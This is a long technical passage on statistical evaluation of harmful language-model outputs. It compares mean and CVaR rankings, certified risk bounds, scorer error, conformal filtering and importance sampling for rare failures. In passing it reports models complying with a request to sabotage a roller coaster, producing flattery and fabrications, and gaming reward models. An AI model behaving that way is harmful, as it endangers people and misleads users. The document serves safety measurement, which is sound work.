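Abhishek and colleagues propose sorting models into risk tiers instead of reading their results as a strict ranking. They would put models with clearly separate CVaR intervals in different tiers, and a developer may treat models within a tier as interchangeable. They also propose that a developer set a maximum CVaR as a tolerance and reject every model above it, however good its mean.

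A CVaR limit of 4 would admit five of the eleven models, and a limit of 0.6 on the mean would admit the same five. Because the two metrics rank the models so similarly, a limit on the mean can reproduce the result of any CVaR limit except one that falls between the two models that swapped places. Accounting for uncertainty makes more difference, since only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would qualify if the developer required the CVaR's whole 95% interval to lie below 4.

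The stronger argument for a tail limit is that an untested model resembling model B could meet a limit on the mean but fail one on the CVaR. A limit on the mean works as a substitute only while new models have distributions of harm like those of the old ones. Choosing the tail limit is difficult because log-risk has no fixed relation to injuries or losses, and a model can lower its score by refusing to answer. A tolerance of 4 therefore has no meaning outside this set of prompts and judges.

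### When the rankings must agree

A simple identity explains why the mean and the CVaR agree so often. If harm scores are never negative, then

worst-*s* CVaR = mean × (share of total harm in the worst *s* of cases) / *s*

The safer models in *SHARP* tend to have more concentrated harm. For Llama 3.1 405B, about 19% of the total log-risk falls in the worst 5% of prompts, so its CVaR is about four times its mean. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share is about 54% and the CVaR is about eleven times the mean. This pattern makes the ratios between the models' CVaRs smaller than the ratios between their means, but two models swap ranks only if the difference in concentration outweighs the difference in means. That happens only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose means differ by 3% while harm is about 11% more concentrated for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

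The identity also limits how much the two rankings can disagree. The worst 5% of cases must account for between 5% and 100% of the harm, so the worst-5% CVaR is always between one and twenty times the mean. If one model's mean is more than twenty times another's, its CVaR must be higher too. When the means are equal, the CVaRs can differ by up to a factor of twenty, as they do for models A and B.

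When harm is rare, CVaR and the mean can become equivalent. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for programs that make a series of decisions and receive a numerical return. If the share of runs that fall short of the maximum return is smaller than the tail share, the tail contains all of those runs, and the rest of the tail is runs that reach the maximum. Similarly, if at most 5% of a model's outputs have a harm score above 0, all of its harm falls in the worst 5%, and its CVaR is exactly twenty times its mean. If this holds for every model in a comparison, the two measures must rank the models identically. This is why models B and C have the same worst-5% CVaR.

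A developer worried about a failure in one output in a thousand learns nothing more from the worst-5% CVaR than from the mean, unless milder harm is common enough to fill the rest of the tail. A narrower tail can separate rare severe failures from rare mild ones, but it leaves fewer cases to measure, such as ten outputs out of 10,000 for the worst 0.1%.

If scores are only 0 or 1, the mean and the CVaR never rank two models in opposite orders. A model that fails with probability *p* has a mean of *p* and a worst-5% CVaR of 20*p*, capped at 1, so all models that fail at least 5% of the time tie at 1. The two measures can disagree only when scores are graded, harm is common enough to extend beyond the chosen tail, and models differ in how concentrated their harm is.

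Measures can also agree strongly when their agreement isn't guaranteed. In finance, *Does the Choice of Performance Measure Influence the Evaluation of Hedge Funds* compared the Sharpe ratio (a fund's average return above a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns) with 12 other performance measures. The measures ranked the 2,763 funds almost identically, even though the funds' returns were far from normally distributed.

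### Where the rankings part

The mean can hide failures in another way when a scale gives credit for good answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from more than 736 clinicians, who scored the harmlessness of models' medical answers from −2 to +2, with −1 or lower indicating a clinically meaningful problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meditron, a medical version of Llama 3.3 70B, had almost the same mean, 0.92 and 0.93. But 7.2% of the ratings for Gemini 2.5 Flash were failures, against 14.8% for Meditron. Meditron must have received more high ratings, which offset its extra failures in the mean even though an excellent answer to one patient does not help another who received a dangerous one.

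Across all twelve models in their results, the mean and the failure rate still produce similar rankings, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. The clinicians' preferences produce a very different ranking. When choosing the better of two anonymous answers, they favoured GPT-OSS-120B most, although it had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, 18.0%. Llama 3.3 70B was second from last in preference but had the second-lowest failure rate, 6.8%. Features such as length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did.

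The models did not all answer the same questions, and some faced more of the difficult cases involving images, so these figures can't establish which model is safest. They do fit the Flan-T5 pattern. A win count shows which answer someone preferred, but not how bad the losing answer was or whether both were dangerous. Replacing the win count with an average severity score would correct much of this, even without computing a CVaR.

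### Does the shape of the tail add anything?

Two models could also have the same mean and CVaR but different tail shapes, meaning that the rate at which scores become rarer as they get more extreme differs between them. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether tail shape can distinguish models that the mean and CVaR can't. Four open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The Detoxify classifier gave every continuation a toxicity probability between 0 and 1.

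To measure shape, Zhou kept only the scores above a high threshold and fitted a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which they exceeded it:

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and follows a power law with tail index *a* = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is negative, the scores have an upper limit.

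Zhou fixed five checks before the 30,000-prompt runs, and a pair of models had to meet all of them:

- The two means differ by less than 0.10, with the whole 95% interval for the difference inside that margin.
- The worst-10% CVaRs differ by less than 0.20, on the same condition.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- A statistical test does not reject the fitted curve for either model.
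- Moving the threshold by two percentage points in either direction changes ξ by less than 0.05.

For a pair that passed, a difference in shape would count only if the two values of ξ were more than 0.10 apart and their 95% intervals did not overlap.

The sample has to be large because only scores above the threshold contribute to the estimate. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two models, Zhou gives the number of tail cases needed from each model as

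*n* ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

When ξ is near zero, this is about 15.7/Δ².

| Difference in ξ to detect | Tail cases per model | Prompts per model if the tail is the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

These numbers are minimums. In simulations with about 1,500 tail cases per model, the stricter interval rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials, but a true difference of 0.10 in fewer than half.

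A pilot study shows how a small sample can mislead. Zhou ran 2,000 prompts through Qwen2.5-3B with and without random noise added to the model's internal representation of the prompts. The noise seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the curve passed the test of fit both times, but each estimate depended on only 100 tail cases. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. There was some warning of this in the pilot, where the intervals were wide and overlapped, running from 0.24 to 1.00 without noise and from 0.65 to 1.33 with it.

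In the full runs, all four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. This result was also misleading, because a score that can't exceed 1 can't have a power-law tail. The classifier had compressed many toxic continuations into a narrow band just below its maximum. A violent threat in a story, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument all scored between 0.995 and 0.998. The curve failed the test of fit for three of the four models. Zhou then replaced each score *s* with log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which spreads out values near 1. At the 99% threshold, the curve fitted all four models, and ξ fell to between −0.18 and 0, which no longer indicated heavy tails. The transformation can't recover differences in severity that the classifier failed to record.

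On the new scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to show a real difference, and only at the 97% quantile, where their ξ estimates differed by 0.139 and the intervals did not overlap. But Qwen's estimate shifted by more than 0.05 when the threshold moved, so the pair failed the fifth check. A researcher who had examined only that quantile could have reported the difference as a discovery.

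The final comparison used the 99% threshold, and only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough in both mean and CVaR to test. Mistral-Nemo was far from the other three models on both measures, which is further evidence that the two measures tend to move together. The remaining two pairs had matching means, but their CVaRs were too uncertain to count as equivalent. In the pair tested, the shape parameter ξ differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped. Zhou therefore rejected the claim that shape adds information in this setting, but warned that the result doesn't prove there is no effect.

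The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only about 300 of each model's 30,000 scores lie above the 99% quantile. The third check requires 500. By the formula, 300 scores are enough to detect a difference of about 0.23 but not the intended 0.10. Detecting a difference of 0.10 at that threshold would require about 157,000 prompts per model, and the test would also need more pairs of models with matching means and CVaRs.

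## How certain is a measured worst case?

Tail metrics depend on only a small part of the data, as in Zhou's study of tail shape, so chance affects them more than it affects a mean. A larger test reduces this sampling error but not the scorer's mistakes, which can make up most of the tail at any test size.

### What a clean test rules out

A test that finds no failures is still compatible with a range of failure rates. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which the probability of no failures in *n* independent outputs drops to 5%:

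(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives the "rule of three":

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 clean outputs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. After 10,000 it is about 0.03%, which would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion requests. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely high failure rates were before the test.

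When a test does find failures, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, the rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only 5%. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, use it to limit the share of attacks that slip past a filter. For a test of 10,000 outputs, it gives these values:

| Failures found | Observed rate per 10,000 | 95% upper bound per 10,000 |
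|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 100 | 118 |

If a test finds one failure, the true failure rate could be nearly five times the observed rate, but with 100 failures the upper bound is only 18% above the observed rate. Precision depends mainly on the number of failures, so even a test of a million outputs leaves the true rate uncertain by a factor of nearly five if it finds only one failure.

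These bounds depend on the number of independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of outputs in a test of a language model. Suppose a developer draws 100 replies to each of 100 prompts and finds no failures. If every reply has the same independent chance of failing, whatever the prompt, the test has 10,000 trials and the bound is 0.03%. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the repeated replies add no information, so the test has only 100 trials and the bound is 3%.

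### How few cases determine a CVaR

A test of 1,000 outputs has ten in its worst 1%. As *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) points out, an estimate of CVaR has two sources of error, because the tester must estimate both where the tail begins and the average beyond that point. When scores vary continuously and the sample is large, the standard error combines the two:

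standard error ≈ √( [*v* + (1 − *s*)*g*²] / (*ns*) )

Here *s* is the share of cases in the tail (so *ns* is the number of tail cases), *v* is the variance of the scores inside the tail, and *g* is the gap between the CVaR and the quantile where the tail begins.

Suppose the worst 1% of a model's scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The true worst-1% CVaR is 0.75, *v* is about 0.021 and *g* is 0.25.

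| Outputs tested | Outputs in the worst 1% | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.73 to 0.77 |

About three quarters of the variance in this example comes from estimating the quantile. A tester who treated the ten worst outputs as an ordinary sample and divided their standard deviation by √10 would omit this variance and report an interval about half as wide as it should be.

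Testers often use the bootstrap instead of formulas. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) describes the method, which is to draw many new samples from the original one with replacement, compute the CVaR of each, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This works poorly when the sample contains few or no failures. Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, so that the true worst-1% CVaR is 0.1. About 37% of tests with 1,000 outputs will contain no failures. Every resample of such a test is also all zeros, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. By the more cautious rule of three, up to 0.3% of outputs could score 1, so the CVaR could be as high as 0.3.

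A confidence interval that relies on a curve fitted to the tail can be too narrow, even with 100 tail cases. In simulations for *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021), nominal 95% intervals for the worst-0.2% CVaR contained the true value close to 95% of the time for most distributions. For one distribution, whose tail approached the fitted curve slowly, the intervals contained the true value only 73% of the time, even with samples of 50,000.

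### A bound that works for any distribution

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on tail metrics that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It uses a fact about sorted samples. If a tester sorts 500 scores from lowest to highest, about 95% of the whole population will score at or below the 475th. For any continuous score, whether it measures toxicity or reply length, the exact share varies from sample to sample in the same way as the 475th smallest of 500 random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Ties can only increase the share, so a lower limit on it remains valid.

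The method has four steps:

1. The tester scores *n* outputs and sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
2. For each position *i* in the list, the tester calculates a limit *bᵢ*, such that at least a share *bᵢ* of the population should score no higher than the *i*-th score. The limits are strict enough that all *n* of them hold at once with 95% probability.
3. The limits form a staircase that climbs to *bᵢ* at the *i*-th score. The share left over at the top, 1 − *bₙ*, goes to the highest possible score.
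4. The tester reads quantiles off the staircase. If the limits hold, each of these is at least as high as the true quantile, so any weighted average of them is an upper bound on the true weighted average.

A single staircase therefore bounds the mean, every quantile and every CVaR. These bounds hold simultaneously, so a developer or outside auditor can choose the metric after seeing the data.

Because of the third step, a useful bound on a narrow tail requires many test outputs. Taken alone, the highest of *n* scores gives the rule of three again, because up to 3/*n* of the population could be worse than anything in the test. A method that assumes nothing about the distribution must allow for all of these cases having the maximum possible score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bound on the worst-*s* CVaR therefore can't be lower than about 3/(*ns*), even if every tested output scores 0. For the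 worst 1%, this minimum is 0.3 with 1,000 outputs and 0.03 with 10,000.

The choice of limits in the second step also matters. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov band subtracts the same amount from the observed share at every position. A Berk–Jones band is narrower near the ends of the list, because the shares vary less there than in the middle. Snell and colleagues added a truncated version, which ignores the low scores that have no effect on the tail.

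They tested these bands on a program that identifies objects in photographs, scoring its mistakes with a loss between 0 and 1. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 500 photographs to choose among 500 settings of the program and calculate the guarantee, and another 1,500 to measure the actual loss.

| Metric and method | Guaranteed limit | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, best method for means | 0.055 | 0.048 |
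| Worst-10% CVaR, truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| Worst-10% CVaR, Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Worst-10% CVaR, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.971 | 0.228 |

The guarantee for the mean is about 15% above the actual value, while the best guarantee for the CVaR is twice the actual value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov result is almost useless because, with 500 photographs and 500 settings to compare, the band subtracts about 0.096 everywhere. This means 9.6% of photographs could still have the maximum loss, and these would fill nearly all of the worst 10%.

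None of the CVaR guarantees failed in 1,000 trials, although the method allows failures in 5% of them, so the bounds were looser than necessary. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, found the same with 200 calibration cases in tasks on medical images, photographs and emotions in text. They set a limit of 0.4 on the worst-20% CVaR of missed labels. With the truncated Berk–Jones bound, the programs always stayed within the limit, but they added so many extra labels that the actual CVaR was typically below 0.1 and their answers were less informative. Their new bound kept the CVaR only 0.08 to 0.14 below the limit and still met the required 90% success rate.

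### Choosing a system prompt

Developers usually place a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's message. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses the bounds from *Quantile Risk Control* to choose one. The developer writes several candidates, runs each on the same set of user requests, scores the replies and calculates an upper bound on the chosen tail metric for each. The developer then rejects any candidate whose bound is above a set limit and picks the one with the most helpful replies from the rest.

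The bounds need an adjustment for the number of candidates. If each of 20 unsafe prompts had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would often pass. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the total risk of error at 5% or less. For a clean test, this replaces the rule of three with a rule of six, since log(0.05/20) is about −6. The developer then needs twice as many outputs for the same bound.

In the main experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for the 11-billion-parameter model Flan-T5-XXL on 3,500 requests from a public dataset. The Detoxify classifier scored the toxicity of each reply, and a reward model scored its helpfulness. The researchers required the 92.5% quantile of toxicity to be at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. The prompt with the highest average reward exceeded this limit on new requests, while the best prompt among those that passed stayed within it. The unsafe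 prompt told the model to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly", and the safer one asked for positivity, knowledge and kindness. Neither mentioned harm, so a developer would have had trouble telling from the wording which was safer. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model complied under the unsafe prompt and refused under the safer one.

The requirement was weak because a limit on the 92.5% quantile permits any level of toxicity in the remaining 7.5% of replies, or 75 million replies in a billion. A stricter quantile or a CVaR limit would have covered more of the tail, but it would have needed more data, and perhaps no candidate would have passed. Zollo and colleagues note that the method can return an empty list, in which case the developer has to improve the model first.

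The adjustment for 20 candidates also assumes that the developer wrote all of them before seeing the results. If a developer reads the failures, rewrites the prompt and tests it on the same requests, the new prompt may succeed only because it fits those requests. Jawad and colleagues address this problem in a method for refining prompts that turn a language model into a filter. Another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, using examples of failures from a separate training set. It receives only coarse answers about the protected test set, and the required confidence rises with each check. The search stops once the protected set can't support another valid answer.

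### When deployment differs from the test

These guarantees all assume that the test requests are an independent random sample from the prompt distribution the model will receive in deployment. If the mix of requests changes, a correct bound can become wrong even though the model is the same. Suppose one kind of request makes up 0.1% of traffic and produces harmful replies 10% of the time, so it contributes one harmful reply per 10,000 requests. If a news story raises its share to 1%, it will contribute ten per 10,000.

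Zollo and colleagues used ordinary requests to bound the median toxicity of replies under one system prompt, then tested the prompt on requests that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The guarantee failed, with an actual median of 0.00083 against a bound of 0.00078. The excess was tiny, and a median isn't a tail metric.

They also corrected the bound for cases where the developer has a sample of the new requests but no scores for the replies. A classifier learns to distinguish old requests from new ones, which shows how much more common each kind of request has become. The method then discards some of the old scored examples, keeping more of those that resemble the new requests, and calculates the bound from the rest with an allowance for classifier errors. The corrected bound was 0.01541, which was valid but nearly 19 times the actual median. The correction assumes that the same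 request would get the same distribution of scores in both settings, and it doesn't cover kinds of requests that never appeared in the old data.

Attackers make the problem harder by changing their requests in response to the defences. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption about the prompt distribution. Their system adjusts a safety setting after every scored reply, tightening it after bad results and loosening it after good ones. For any sequence of requests, even one chosen by an opponent, the CVaR of the replies so far exceeds its target by at most a constant divided by √*T*, where *T* is the number of replies.

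For the worst-5% CVaR of a score between 0 and 1, the constant in the proof is a little over 100. The guarantee therefore rules nothing out for the first 10,000 replies, and after a million it still allows an excess of about 0.11. Actual results may be much better. The method also needs a score for every reply, and it corrects its setting only after the harm has occurred.

### When the scorer is wrong

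Sampling error shrinks as the test grows, but scorer error doesn't. In a hypothetical test of one million outputs, 1,000 are harmful. The scorer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged outputs are harmful. The measured rate is 0.59%, almost six times the true rate of 0.1%. If a flag counts as a score of 1 and anything else as 0, the measured worst-1% CVaR is 0.59 and the true one is 0.10. Testing a billion outputs would make the measured values more precise but would not correct these errors.

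False alarms can also hide progress. If the developer halves the number of harmful outputs to 500, the scorer will still flag about 5,450 outputs, only 8% fewer than before.

A developer who knows the scorer's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this case, (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) gives the correct harm rate of 0.1%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. A developer who estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.55% instead of 0.5% would calculate a harm rate of 0.04%, less than half the true value. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would require human labels for more than 75,000 harmless outputs.

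Having people check the flagged outputs is a cheaper remedy. If they label a random 400 of the 5,895, the developer can estimate that 900 of the 5,895 are harmful, give or take about 200. The 100 harmful outputs that the scorer missed are much harder to find because they make up only about one in 10,000 of the unflagged outputs. A person who read 1,000 unflagged outputs would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one.

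Graded scores have the same problem in a less obvious form. An output can rank near the top because it is very harmful or because the scorer overrated it, so selecting the highest scores also selects for large overestimates. Suppose each score is the true harm plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Errors that average zero cancel out in the mean but not in the tail. On average, outputs in the worst 1% by score are only half as far above the mean in true harm as their scores suggest, and the measured CVaR is about 41% further above the mean than the true CVaR. When harm is rare and false alarms are frequent, as in the million outputs, most of the tail can be error. Training a model to score highly on a reward model creates a similar problem, because it favours responses that the reward model overrates.

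One response is to let the scorer decline to judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model searches the web for more information when it is uncertain, and passes the case to human review if it remains uncertain. Human labels determine how much uncertainty to tolerate, so that the error rate among the cases it judges stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. For rare harm, a limit on the overall error rate isn't enough, because a judge that called all one million outputs harmless would be wrong only 0.1% of the time.

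### Calibrating a scorer with human ratings

*Conformal Tail Risk Control* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a way to filter outputs using a machine scorer that may be badly wrong. Human ratings of the outputs that pass the filter determine how strict it must be, so the developer doesn't need to know the scorer's error rates.

The developer starts with a calibration set of prompts, each with several candidate replies that both people and the machine have scored. For any cutoff on the machine score, the filter keeps the replies below it, and the developer records the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt. A lower cutoff keeps fewer replies, so these worst ratings cannot rise. The developer calculates the CVaR of these ratings across prompts, adds a margin for sampling error, and selects the highest cutoff that keeps the total within the target.

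Suppose the target is a worst-10% CVaR of 0.25, and the calibration set gives these illustrative values:

| Cutoff on the machine score | CVaR of human ratings | With margin | Within target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.38 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.23 | Yes |

The developer would use a cutoff of 0.3. The margin is necessary because the estimate at 0.5, in the middle row, meets the target but could easily do so by luck. In deployment, the system draws replies to each new prompt until one has a machine score below 0.3, then sends it to the user.

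The guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, the CVaR of the human ratings will be no higher than the target on new prompts from the same distribution. It holds even if the machine scorer is poor. If the scorer gives low scores to many replies that people consider toxic, calibration sets a stricter cutoff, and the system has to draw more replies before one passes. With a very bad scorer, there may be no practical cutoff that meets the target.

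Chen and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the margin. Two use bands like those in *Quantile Risk Control* and are valid for any sample size. They recommend the third, which is tailored to the chosen metric. It treats the CVaR as a weighted sum of sorted scores and relies on such sums approaching a normal distribution as the sample grows. This gives a smaller margin, but the guarantee becomes exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set.

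They tested all three on 10,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, using 6,000 for calibration and 4,000 for testing. Llama 2 7B wrote 40 replies to each prompt, and they removed poor or repetitive ones, leaving up to 32. The targets for the CVaR of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts ranged from 0.15 to 0.35.

The original Detoxify classifier was used in place of human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data served as the faulty machine scorer. The rank correlation between the "human" and machine scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the version. In all three cases, every method kept the average CVaR on the test prompts below the target at a confidence setting of 95%. The recommended margin came closest to the target and needed the fewest draws per reply, and its advantage was largest for the worst 10%. The number of draws fell as the correlation rose.

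The experiment supports the mathematics and shows that better scorers make the filter cheaper. It is less informative about how the method would work with real raters, who get tired and disagree with each other. It also used up to 32 ratings for each of 6,000 prompts, far more than most developers could afford.

With fewer ratings, the recommended margin may be too small. When Shi and colleagues tried it with 200 calibration cases and a confidence setting of 90%, the worst-20% CVaR stayed within its limit in only about 84% of trials on each of their three tasks. Part of this shortfall probably arose because they compared each limit with the CVaR of 500 new cases, which varies by chance, while the guarantee is about the CVaR of the whole population. By a normal approximation, a margin that was exactly right for the population would pass this check about 86% of the time. Narrower tails are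 a more serious concern, because the worst 1% of 200 cases contains only two cases, compared with 40 in the worst 20%, and two is too few for a normal approximation.

The method also can't correct errors in the human ratings. If raters overlook a confident but false statement about a drug, the calibration treats that reply as harmless, and the filter may let through many others like it. Suppose raters notice only 80% of harmful replies, giving those a 1 and everything else a 0. A certified CVaR of 0.20 could then correspond to a true value of 0.25. Expert raters reduce this problem but don't remove it, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians show. People who rate single replies also can't see harm that develops over a long conversation.

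Some failures will be absent from the calibration set. Even if people rated all 192,000 replies that the experiment could have included, a failure that occurs once in a million replies would have about an 83% chance of not appearing. The guarantee would still be correct, because such a rare failure barely changes the worst-10% CVaR.

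## How can harm too rare to sample be measured?

Most ordinary-sized tests contain no examples of a failure that occurs once in a million replies, and a test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, researchers make the failure more common under controlled conditions, then correct the estimate for the increase.

### Why direct sampling fails

The direct estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of replies. If the true rate is *p* and the tester draws *n* independent replies, the typical error as a fraction of *p* is

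relative standard error = √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

Since *np* is the expected number of failures, an error of about 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. That takes a million replies if the rate is one in 10,000, 100 million if it is one in a million, and 100 billion if it is one in a billion. A tester who wants the elicitation probability of each prompt has to repeat this sampling for every prompt.

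If the true failure rate is one in a million, a test with 10,000 replies will usually find no failures and give an estimate of zero. If it does find any, the estimate will be at least one in 10,000, which is at least 100 times the true rate. The average estimate over many such tests would approach the true rate, but no single test of this size can give even a rough estimate of it.

### Sampling from a different model

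In importance sampling, the tester draws replies from a comparison model that produces harmful replies often, and gives each reply a weight that corrects for this. The comparison model is usually a version of the target model that researchers have altered to make the harm common. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the target model produces reply *x*, *q*(*x*) for the probability that the comparison model does, and *h*(*x*) for a score of 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

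P(harm) = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The last sum is an average over the comparison model's replies. The tester can therefore estimate it by drawing *k* replies from that model, adding up the weights *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of the harmful ones, and dividing by *k*.

Suppose the target model has only two possible harmful replies, A and B, with a total probability of one in a million.

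| Harmful reply | Probability under the target model | Probability under the comparison model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0000008 | 0.2 | 0.000004 |
| B | 0.0000002 | 0.1 | 0.000002 |

Among 1,000 replies from the comparison model, the tester should see about 200 copies of A and 100 of B. The estimate is then (200 × 0.000004 + 100 × 0.000002)/1,000 = 0.000001, which is correct. Its relative standard error is about 5%, and direct sampling would need about 385 million replies to match that.

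The estimate is right on average for any comparison model that can produce every harmful reply the target model can, but a badly matched model makes individual estimates very unreliable. Suppose the comparison model produces A only once in 100,000 replies, so that A's weight is 0.08. About 99% of tests with 1,000 replies will contain no A, and their estimates will be around 0.0000002, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining 1%, a single A adds 0.00008 to the estimate, which is 80 times the true rate. Nothing in the tests that miss A reveals the error, because they contain plenty of harmful replies, all with the same weight.

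Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If harmful replies make up a share *r* of the comparison model's output, then

(relative standard error)² = (1/*k*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

The first term is large when the comparison model rarely produces harm. The second contains *D*, a chi-square divergence, which is zero if the comparison model has multiplied the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor and grows as those factors become more uneven. The two terms are about 2.3 and 0.3 in the table's example, but about 9 and 64,000 when the comparison model neglects A. So a comparison model can produce harm often and still give a poor estimate of how often the target model does.

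Long replies make uneven weights more likely. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the weight is a product too. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

### Harmful requests, one at a time

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities in their paraphrase experiment. To limit the spread of the weights, they could blend the comparison model's token probabilities with the target model's, or have the comparison model write only the opening tokens and the target model write the rest. Every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1, so a longer reply doesn't increase the spread. They used a tenth of the harmful requests to choose one comparison model for each target model, and drew 1,000 replies per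 request.

For most requests, the results agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 replies. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, not counting the replies they used to choose the comparison model. On the leading questions that test for flattery and fabrication, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, the rarer of the two.

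This check covers only fairly common harm. A direct test with 10,000 replies can't register a non-zero rate below one in 10,000, and if it finds a rate of one in 1,000, the 95% interval still runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out every request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 tries, which is most of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Some published estimates are far below the range of the check. One request has an estimated probability of five in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B, although a paraphrase of the same request has an estimate of 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B. These tiny values may be right, but a comparison model that gave too little probability to the target's most likely harmful replies would also produce them.

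Extrapolation avoids the weights. The tester blends the token probabilities of the target model and an altered model in several proportions, measures the harm rate of each blend by direct sampling, and extends the trend to estimate the rate for the target model alone. For example, if blends with 40%, 60% and 80% of the target model give harmful replies 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, extending a straight line through the logarithms of these rates gives an estimate of 0.01% for the target model.

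Unlike importance sampling, extrapolation isn't guaranteed to be right on average, because the trend may not stay straight. It can also miss a kind of failure that the target model occasionally produces but the altered model never does. Adding more of the altered model wouldn't make such failures more common, so the trend would reflect only the failures that both models produce.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

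Yang and colleagues wanted to test importance sampling on much rarer events, so they chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate. In most tests, the event was a chosen token appearing somewhere in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. They used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the chosen token's probability is available even in replies where it never appears. For each ordinary reply, Yang and colleagues added up the token's probability at every position until it first appeared, then averaged these sums over many replies. If the token has a probability of two in ten billion at each of 50 positions, the reply's sum is about one in 100 million. The averages serve as reference values, and their standard errors are only about 1% for the rarest events.

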